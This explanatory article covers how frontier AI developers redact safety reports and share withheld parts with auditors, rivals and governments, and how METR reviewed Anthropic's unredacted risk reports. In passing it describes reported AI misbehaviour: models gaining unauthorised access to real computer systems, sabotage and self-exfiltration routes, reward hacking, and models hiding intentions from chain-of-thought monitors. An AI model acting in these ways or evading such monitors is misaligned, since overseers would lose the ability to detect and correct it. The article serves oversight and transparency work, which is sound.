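# Confidential sharing of frontier AI safety documents with auditors and rival developers

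## What safety documents contain and why parts of them are kept back

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Each company's safety documentation describes its models' dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, the incidents those models have caused, and the company's own judgement of the risk. The companies publish some of this documentation and hold back the rest. Confidential sharing means showing the unpublished part to a few chosen readers, such as independent assessors or rival developers, on terms that limit who sees what and what they may do with it.

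Definitions of "frontier" differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 instead use the amount of computation in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) adopts both thresholds in its own definition. Few companies build such models under either definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest, but no company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the best mark for sharing information, a B+. It also publishes unusually long accounts of its own safeguards,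 so much of what outsiders know about the withholding of safety evidence comes from its documents.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card is the public document that a developer issues with a model to summarise its tests and safeguards. A typical one, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, covers safety tests run before release, the models' behaviour when users try to break the usage rules, "reward hacking" (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), the models' safety when they operate a computer, and whether they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Developers sometimes publish these cards late or not at all. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI skipped the card for GPT-4.1.

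In a risk report, a developer estimates how large a given risk from its models is and argues for that estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risk. The company expects to issue a new one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model or model family at release, the risk report covers the whole company, including models that only its staff can use, and examines security and safeguards as well as what the models can do. It covers four dangers: sabotage by the models themselves, automated research that speeds up too fast, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. For each, Anthropic explains how the harm could come about, which models matter, what they can do and what stands in the way. It then rates the risk in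 two ways: how much its models add to the risk already posed by other companies' models, and how much risk the world would face if every developer behaved like Anthropic.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author breaks that conclusion into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so that a critic can find the weak ones. Risk reports use a similar structure but don't always set out to show that the system is safe enough, since an honest estimate of the risk could come out too high. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on a trial risk report from 2025, called that report the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model. The hedge is fair, because Anthropic had promised "affirmative cases" of this kind only for more capable future models, and had described them as uncharted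 territory.

### What one public report leaves out

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company had released only to a limited set of customers. It examines the risk that the model, working with wide access inside an organisation, might act on its own in ways that make later serious harm more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic reasons that the model would have to attempt something harmful and succeed, so it separately estimates how likely the model is to try and how likely monitoring and security are to stop it. It applies both estimates to six routes to harm, such as planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control, and concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation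 and security processes, and says that the standard of rigour in these processes would be inadequate for much more capable models.

Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview probably has no hidden, consistent bad aims, partly because earlier Claude models, made in much the same way, went into heavy use without showing signs of them. It concedes that this argument has weakened, because Mythos Preview is further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models were of theirs, but holds that "there is still a valid continuity argument" on the aspects of development that matter most for alignment. In a footnote at that point, Anthropic says it has cut some content to protect intellectual property. The same footnote follows a passage on the company's deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, where it reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a coherently misaligned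 one.

Cutting a passage like this before a document goes to a wider group of readers is called redaction. The reasoning in both passages depends on how Anthropic trains its models, and the missing text presumably describes that training. Public readers can see the conclusion, an outline of the reasoning and how confident the company says it is, but not the facts they would need to judge whether the new training resembled the old.

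Public safety documents leave out passages marked as redacted, and also some evidence that was never in the full report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and also put questions to Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told it privately that an automated check of training environments had failed to run on 4 per cent of them.

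Vishwarupe and colleagues set out the same gap for safety claims across the industry, using invented but typical examples:

| Claim | What a checker would need | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the scoring rules, the exact model version | The prompts and the instructions to the people scoring |
| Outside testers found no significant help with weapons of mass destruction | The test procedure, the threshold for "significant" and the reason for it | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
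| The model resists 99% of attempts to bypass its safeguards | The attempts themselves, the scoring rules, the model version tested | The attempts and the scoring rules |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method, the testers' qualifications | A clear method, and testers from outside the company |

They call the pattern an "evidential inversion", meaning that the more a claim matters to a release decision, the less an outsider can rerun the test behind it. The ranking is their judgement, informed by two published transparency indexes, not a count of documents. Their point about the form of the claims is harder to dispute. Unlike a measurement such as "the model scores X", the claim that "the model is safe enough" depends on a threshold that somebody chose, and that choice is often unpublished.

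### Four reasons for withholding

Developers explain their redactions in general terms. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The company has since reused this wording with small changes. By the Mythos Preview report, it had dropped "directly" and added "proprietary" to "commercially sensitive". These changes may only be editing, but both widen what the company can redact. In practice, developers have four kinds of motive for secrecy, and none would publicly give the fourth as a reason.

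**The material could help someone cause harm.** A test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon contains questions about making one and a standard for good answers. Prompts that defeat a safeguard are working attacks until someone repairs it. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want far more disclosure, accept that some tests of this kind are too dangerous even for confidential review. They say the developer must then make a weaker claim and not cite the hidden test as proof that a model is fit for release.

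**Publishing some details could help someone attack the company.** rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of the report, gives an example. Anthropic published how much of its internal AI traffic its monitors sample, down to 0.02 per cent for the least-watched category. It also admitted that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted version. It listed ten controls that protect its model weights (the numerical files that make up a trained model), and cut the caveats on six of them without indicating which six. Human intruders are one concern, but Anthropic also wanted to keep the monitoring weaknesses out of search indexes and AI training data, presumably because a later model could learn from them how to avoid detection.

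**It has commercial value.** Training methods are expensive to develop, and companies would soon explain fewer risks if doing so meant giving those methods away. This reason is legitimate, but it is the easiest of the first three to stretch, because the company weighs its own commercial loss against the public's benefit. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal for legislation, would have let developers redact system cards to protect public safety or the safety and security of the model, but it did not list commercial value as a reason for redaction.

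**Some material is kept back because it is embarrassing or legally risky.** This includes ignored warnings, failed safeguards and disputes among senior staff, and keeping it secret does not serve the public. Developers do sometimes publish such things. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the worst disclosure in the August report, which was that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for eleven months on the platforms where roughly 50,000 outside contractors talked to Claude. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

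A company trying to hide its failures would probably not have published that. But Anthropic fully redacted one incident in the same report. It had asked an instance of its own model Mythos 5, with access to internal documents, to review the draft. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about model alignment, and Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out. Mythos 5 is a Claude model, so it is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic may also have had a very good reason for the redaction, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

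### Why a redacted page cannot settle the motive

Readers can see where a redaction falls, the argument around it and the company's label for it, but that label can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were labelled intellectual property, and METR found that one of those contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was labelled public safety but also concerned the company's own operational security. METR broadly accepted the redactions, but it could not have spotted either labelling error without access to the redacted text.

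A company may also have more than one reason to cut the same passage. A description of a gap in monitoring would help an intruder, and it would also show that the company had not fixed the gap. An outsider therefore cannot infer the motive from the passage's subject. Even someone who reads the full text may not learn why the company cut it, but they can judge whether one of the first three reasons would have justified the cut anyway.

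Silent omissions are even harder to question, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) gave the August report credit for its candour on the condition that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which he had no way to test.

Legislators have faced the same difficulty. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) listed questions that it said the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, what task prompts the models had received, and how one model had tried to obtain funds. Disclosing the prompts might help someone reproduce the behaviour, while disclosing an ignored warning would mostly help someone suing the company. Outsiders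 cannot tell from a missing answer whether the company withheld it for safety or to protect itself.

### Who else could use the withheld parts

Developers could publish more than they do, and the disclosures of August 2026 suggest that they can include many unflattering details without obvious harm. But publishing everything would reveal weaknesses in safeguards to attackers and training methods to competitors. If developers keep everything secret, outsiders have to trust the safety claims of a company that profits from the model. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". Brundage and colleagues add that openness alone would not solve this problem even if it were safe, because much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret.

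Outside assessors, rival developers and governments could use the withheld parts without the general public seeing them. Outside assessors are independent bodies that examine a developer's models or claims. Evaluators test the models, and auditors check claims and practices against evidence. An assessor who could see how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview could judge whether the continuity argument holds. Rival developers could check their own systems for the faults Anthropic found in its own. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly to prompt such checks, and a competitor who knew exactly how one setting had turned off both the filters and their log would know where to look. If a company learns that its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, government biosecurity officials need to know before the model is on sale so that they can prepare, and they need more detail than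 anyone should publish.

The reasons for withholding information depend on who would receive it. Working attacks on a safeguard are dangerous to publish but useful to a rival's safety team, because the rival's own safeguards may be vulnerable to them. A training method would be very valuable commercially to that rival, though of little use to a biosecurity official. An assessor may need to see both the attacks and the training method, and leaking either would do real damage.

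## How material and recipients are sorted into access rings

Different passages of a safety report should go to different readers, so a developer has to break the report into items and decide who should receive each one.

An access ring is a defined group of recipients who may see material up to a stated level of sensitivity. In the simplest arrangement, the rings are concentric, with the public on the outside and a few of the developer's own staff at the centre. Members of each inner ring can see everything available to the outer rings, plus additional material. "Ring" is a descriptive term, and published schemes use "tiers" or "categories" instead.

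### Splitting, weighing and placing

A developer has split a document far enough when each group of readers can safely see either all of an item or none of it. "Biological testing" is too broad to be a single item because the model's score, the test questions and the model's best answers carry very different dangers.

The developer then considers what good would come from sharing the item with each group of possible readers. Most of the benefit comes from the better decisions those readers could make. The benefit to the public is harder to assess because few people will act on any single test result, but public scrutiny as a whole gives developers a reason to be careful.

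The developer also has to estimate the harm that sharing could cause. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that malicious actors could intercept shared information and that the intended recipients could misuse it. A working attack could be stolen from an assessor with weak computer security, even if nobody there would use it. A rival is a bad recipient for a product plan, however good its security, because its managers would want to act on it.

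Each item then goes to the widest ring whose additional readers bring more benefit than harm. Suppose that showing an item to assessors does 10 units of good and 2 of harm, and that publishing it would raise the totals to 11 and 10. Publication would add 1 unit of good and 8 of harm, so the item should stay with the assessors, even though the total benefit would still exceed the total harm. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure such units.

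Sixteen companies accepted a rough version of this test in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. They promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*). This creates two rings, the public and trusted actors, and the quoted text does not distinguish between the needs of different trusted actors.

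### What the published schemes put where

Kolt and colleagues had already proposed something more specific. They sort information into three categories by subject and attach a list of recipients to each:

- Development and deployment covers training runs, architecture, computing power, data and planned uses. Only governments receive it.
- Risks and harms covers test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Governments, other developers and independent experts receive it.
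- Mitigations covers safeguards, alignment techniques, security standards and internal procedures, and it goes to the same three groups.

The scheme keeps commercially sensitive material from competitors while letting them learn from one another's failures. A report on an incident, for example, would describe the dangerous use of the model but omit the model's architecture, training methods and data. The version for rivals and experts might also omit the developer's name, while governments with good security would receive it. Only developers that contribute information would receive any. This condition fits a later account by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-funded non-profit through which member developers share some safety and security information. The Forum says such sharing typically runs in both directions and depends heavily on trust.

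Sorting by subject works badly where subjects overlap. In their appendix on biology, Kolt and colleagues reserve the list of biology-related training data for governments, but they let other developers learn which papers and laboratory protocols the company decided to include or leave out because of their possible misuse. A full account of those decisions would reveal part of the list. Alignment techniques, the methods developers use to shape a model's aims and behaviour, are even harder to sort. Kolt and colleagues note that such a technique is both a capability and a mitigation, so it is unclear whether rivals and experts should receive it or only governments. They offer no precise definition that would settle this.

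The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, covers a single kind of test and divides the material much more finely. The Forum based the tiers on expert discussions it held, and they reflect its member companies' early thinking. Tier 1, which is for the public, includes the research question, general method, kind of participants, main findings and limitations. A report on a benchmark (a standard test) should also include one sample question, with anything hazardous removed.

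Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors. They may see fully specified threat models (detailed accounts of how someone could cause harm), detailed methods and interpretations of results, and the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance. Tier 3 is private and covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets, which stay with the developer and the few parties who need them for a decision, such as an evaluator or a national security agency.

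The Forum's rule is more cautious than a plain comparison of benefit and harm. It allows wider sharing only with high confidence that this creates no hazard, whether by spreading dangerous knowledge or by drawing attention to a possible misuse. The 2024 commitments instead require openness unless the harm would be disproportionate. When nobody knows how dangerous an item is, a company following the commitments would have to publish it, while a company following the tiers would hold it back. Such uncertainty is common in biology, so the choice of default will often determine how widely an item is shared.

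Placement can also depend on what a test finds. Eight of the eighteen entries in the Forum's list carry an asterisk for this reason. For instance, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if that would direct the public to one with an exploitable weakness. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want more disclosure than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because the results are then less hazardous and outsiders need to be able to check the claim.

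This flexibility is sensible, but it has a drawback that the Forum does not discuss. If a company always names its models except when the results are bad, readers can infer bad results from a missing name. A developer could avoid this by deciding what the public report will include before running the test, though it would then have to leave out some harmless details.

Developers also use their newest models internally before anyone outside can try them. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company should tell outsiders about models that do privileged work, such as AI research or producing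 training data, including models that customers can also use.

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into four categories. Capabilities include benchmark scores and the share of the company's computing power that goes to internal models. Usage covers the tasks those models do and how long they run without human direction. Safety mitigations cover monitoring and the attempts to defeat it, and governance covers prohibited uses, access and internal review. For each category, they recommend publishing a high-level account and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties such as METR.

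For some items, a short delay before publication solves much of the problem. A developer could tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to its public ones, then publish the same information later. Figures on computing power need more care, because revealing a sudden shift towards internal research could prompt competitors to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalised or summary figure. If no safe summary exists, they suggest disclosing the figure under a non-disclosure agreement or in a confidential report to a regulator.

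They also divide the category that gave Kolt and colleagues the most trouble into alignment practices and safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, and describing them will generally not show anyone how to break it. Safeguards catch particular violations, so a description of a specific monitor or filter could help someone get past it. This distinction is useful but deals only with security, and an alignment practice that is safe to describe may still be very valuable to a competitor.

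The schemes differ most over specific weaknesses and details of training:

| Material | Kolt and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, for biological tests | Charnock and colleagues, for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of test results | Governments, developers, experts | Public, unless the result is itself hazardous | Public |
| Specific weaknesses | Governments, developers, experts | Those who need them for a decision, until fixed | Regulators and trusted third parties |
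| Alignment techniques | Unsettled | Not covered | Public in outline |
| Details of training | Governments | Developer, and others only where needed | Regulators and trusted third parties |

The disagreement arises partly because the three schemes have different purposes. Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to oversee a company, so they mention competitors mainly as a reason for caution. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to improve their own safeguards, and competitors are among the most useful readers for that purpose.

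A developer could also start with the questions outsiders need answered instead of the documents it already has. METR took this approach in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025), which describes areas for risk transparency and specific technical questions that a developer could answer. Starting from questions exposes omissions, because a company that sorts only its existing documents will miss anything nobody wrote down.

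### Who checks the sorting

Companies do most of this sorting themselves, and they have an interest in the result. Charnock and colleagues accept that, for now, developers will decide what to disclose publicly and what to disclose in private. They suggest starting with four questions that they think would be valuable to answer, with little burden or risk to the company: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safety measures apply to the internal models, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

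If a developer counts its own embarrassment as a harm, it will move its worst failures towards the innermost ring. Charnock and colleagues recognise the danger to a company's reputation but think the value of finding weaknesses early probably outweighs it. They would allow assessors to keep some reviews of internal governance confidential, because companies may be more open with a reviewer who will not publish. That openness is useful, but the public then depends entirely on the reviewer to get failures fixed.

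Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that someone else review the decision. In their scheme for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, authors would put the evidence for each safety claim in a public, controlled or restricted tier. Controlled evidence would go to a confidential panel or to approved independent auditors. The panel would check whether the evidence was sensitive enough to justify secrecy, and could move it to a less restricted tier if it was not. The review is meant to catch authors who overstate the sensitivity of their evidence to avoid publishing it, and those who understate it. However, the scheme would cover only research papers, and developers never submit most of their safety documentation to a conference.

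### Sorting the readers

Assessors do not all need the same material, so a single ring for assessors is usually too broad. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (October 2026). The first tier is for narrow investigations, the second provides more information, and the third provides access much like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is in the third tier but is still not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

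OpenAI says it gives assessors access "based on what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Apollo Research, which is looking for models that might covertly work against their developers' intentions, will see training data, flagged behaviours and records of past interventions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

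A single set of trust tiers is easier to run, because the company decides only once how far it trusts each assessor. Sorting by task takes more work but exposes less, since even a highly trusted assessor receives only what its evaluation requires. The company can combine the two by using the tier to limit what an assessor may see and the task to determine what it receives within that limit.

### Six items from an invented developer

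Suppose that a developer called Northmoor is preparing to release a model. It has tested the model's knowledge of biology, found faults in a safeguard, and reduced the model's tendency to deceive people. It might sort six items from its records as follows:

| Item | Widest suitable ring | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a biological test | Public | It informs people about the risk without teaching them anything dangerous |
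| The test questions | Assessors | An assessor needs them to judge the test, and a leak could help someone cause harm |
| A safeguard's failure rate for each type of request | Assessors | It shows whether the safeguard works, and also where it is easiest to beat |
| A new jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards | Rival developers, and assessors | It may work on other companies' models |
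| A training method that reduced deception | Assessors | They need it to check the claim, and a competitor could copy it |
| The release date | Internal, with an exception for the auditor | A competitor could plan around it |

Northmoor can publish the score only because it was unremarkable. If the model had crossed a danger threshold, the Forum's tiers would allow the company to publish the level of risk and withhold most of the rest. The test questions also lose their value if they leak into training data, because a later model can score well by having seen the answers, or a developer can tune a model to the test. Northmoor can still publish one harmless sample question.

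Northmoor could split the failure rate again, into an overall figure and a breakdown by type of request. The overall figure, such as "the filter missed about 3 per cent of harmful requests", is useful to the public and gives attackers little help. The breakdown might show that the filter misses 20 per cent of harmful requests in one language, and attackers would then switch to that language. Rivals have less use for the breakdown, because their filters will probably fail in different places.

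The published schemes conflict on whether Northmoor should share the jailbreak with other developers. Kolt and colleagues would share it, since they include vulnerabilities and exploits in the test results that developers should receive. Under the Forum's tiers, a specific vulnerability would stay private until the developer had fixed it or a set time, such as twelve months, had passed. Until then, Northmoor could tell other companies that such a weakness existed, without naming the model or the method. Waiting protects Northmoor's users, but twelve months is a long time to leave other developers' users exposed if the same attack works on their models. Northmoor should probably repair its own model within days and then send the full method to the other developers at risk. Publication can wait until they have repaired their models.

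The training method is the hardest item to place. If it makes models less deceptive, the world would gain most from every developer using it, but Northmoor would bear nearly all the commercial loss from sharing it. Whether rivals should have it therefore depends on how much weight that loss deserves, which no sorting procedure can settle. Sharing it with assessors is the smallest step that lets an outsider check the claim, but even this can be contentious. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings, who said that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

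A competitor that learned the release date early could time its own launch to match, or cut short its safety tests to launch first, even though the date is harmless in the ordinary sense and will be public within weeks. US competition authorities made a related distinction in 2014. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their guidance somewhat reassured companies that exchange technical information about cyber threats, but not those that exchange strategic plans. The auditor needs the date so it can finish the review before the model goes on sale.

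### Why the rings are not strictly nested

On a single scale of sensitivity, the jailbreak would rank well above the release date, because it is a working attack and the date is business news. Anyone cleared for the jailbreak would also be cleared for the date, so Northmoor would reveal its launch plans to any competitor it shared the jailbreak with.

The scale fails because it combines two kinds of sensitivity. The jailbreak is dangerous but has little commercial value, and the reverse is true of the release date. A rival's safety team can be trusted with dangerous material but not commercial material, while an auditor may need both. An evaluator who tests only biological knowledge needs the test questions, which the rival should not have, but has no use for the jailbreak, which the rival needs. Concentric rings cannot place the evaluator and the rival correctly, because each should receive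 something the other does not.

Northmoor would do better to keep a table, with a row for each item and a column for each recipient, than to give each recipient a single clearance level. A full table is tedious to maintain, so rings are still a useful starting point for routine material. Exceptions to the rings should be explicit, because an employee who remembers only that a recipient is "in the inner ring" will eventually send the wrong file.

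Northmoor must also check what the items reveal in combination. A jailbreak report that names an unannounced model reveals to a competitor that the model exists, and a note that the fix "will ship with the launch on the 14th" reveals the date Northmoor meant to withhold. Before sending the report, Northmoor should remove the model's name and the schedule and leave only what the other company needs to test and repair its own safeguards.

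## How an auditor reviews a developer's unredacted report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports as an auditor since 2025, with access to text and evidence that the public cannot see. Five entries in *Updates*, METR's list of publications, are reviews of this kind.

| Published | Subject | What Anthropic provided | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full text, an internal review, test data, written answers and interviews | Risk is low |
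| 12 March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full text, an internal review, written answers | Risk is very low but not negligible |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, in the February 2026 risk report | A private supplement | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish it |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report | Risk is low, with doubts about the method |
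| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 risk report | The private version of the report, internal data, interviews | Risk was low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

A misaligned model pursues aims its makers did not intend, and sabotage is one way it could act on those aims. The two reviews of automated research cover a separate danger, which is that AI could make research move too fast.

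### The handover and the questions

Anthropic wrote the pilot report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 20 August 2025, it gave a small team at METR a draft that showed the planned redactions and the replacement text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the ten weeks that followed. Anthropic and METR talked in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic soon added a parallel review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic also gave METR sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR had permission to speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

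METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew of every unusual feature that could substantially change what the model could do. The checklist helps with omissions that readers can't spot, because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without saying anything false, but it can't do so when someone has asked about that fact directly.

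METR reproduced the checklist in its review but could not publish the answers. It had asked Anthropic to make them available to its staff, which gave employees a chance to object to any answer they knew was wrong. METR also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. A single interview could do little to verify the ten assumptions.

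The answers led METR to ask for more detail in five areas:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more effective computing power had gone into each new model
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on

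The question about written reasoning led to the clearest correction. Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, partly to look for bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the text while still acting on it. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on this reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, and METR would probably not have discovered it by reading the draft alone.

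METR had to take Anthropic's answers about computing power and whistleblowing largely on trust. It got further details of Anthropic's method for estimating computing power but could not directly verify the estimates. On whistleblowing, Anthropic said that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage risks.

For Opus 4.6, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points within about three weeks. It worried, for example, that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic sent further results from its checks of those tasks, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

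In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that one experiment had problems in its method and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

The three later reviews used very different amounts of evidence. In May 2026, METR used a private supplement and answers it already had from the Opus 4.6 review. The supplement contained an internal review, some results from Anthropic's tracking of its research pace, and the questions from a staff survey. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic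 engaged them before it announced the wider access for outside evaluators that METR now has.

The work published in November was much larger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The internal data included scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

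### Four criteria for judging a redaction

During the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions, as long as it revealed nothing confidential. METR judged them by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
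- **Materiality:** whether any redacted text matters to the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

A redaction can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a company might remove a single sentence for an honest commercial reason, but the whole argument might depend on that sentence.

METR found the pilot's redactions relatively small. They covered the state of Anthropic's internal research and details of how it filtered training data, trained its models and changed them between generations. METR agreed that the redacted text fell under Anthropic's two stated reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and thought that publishing it would bring little benefit or do harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the text, so readers could be confident that the company had not secretly cut anything else.

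Two pieces of redacted information did matter to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the details but recommended that it summarise them. The final report gave some details of the difference between the two models. It also disclosed that Anthropic had shared the computing estimate with METR, though readers still could not check the estimate themselves.

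The materiality test is too narrow as written. It covers only text that bears on a disagreement, but redacted text can matter just as much when it is the reason the reviewer agrees. METR applied the test more usefully in the pilot, treating the two redactions as material even though they supported Anthropic's case.

METR used the same criteria for the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. It found labelling faults, but concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought that some information from one passage could be made public with little downside.

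The criteria apply only to text that a company has written into a report and then removed. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that was never in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not review whether each piece belonged there. The gap was wider in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which had no redactions to judge even though Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal tracking and a staff survey. A company that summarises its evidence from the start has nothing to redact, so it can withhold more than a company that writes everything down and marks what it removes. A fifth criterion, on whether the company should have included its other relevant evidence, would deal with this.

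### What the reviews changed

METR grades its objections by how much they could affect the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. METR raised no critical issues in its first three reviews.

An earlier version of the pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, although METR had also raised some new ones. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be acting on misaligned aims almost by instinct, without spelling them out in its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

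For Opus 4.6, METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February 2026 and received a revised report on 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough, ideally in testable form, which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

METR published a review of each version and recommends its review of the original report. This is good practice because if an auditor publishes only its review of the corrected version, readers cannot tell whether the company did careful work or relied on the auditor to find its mistakes.

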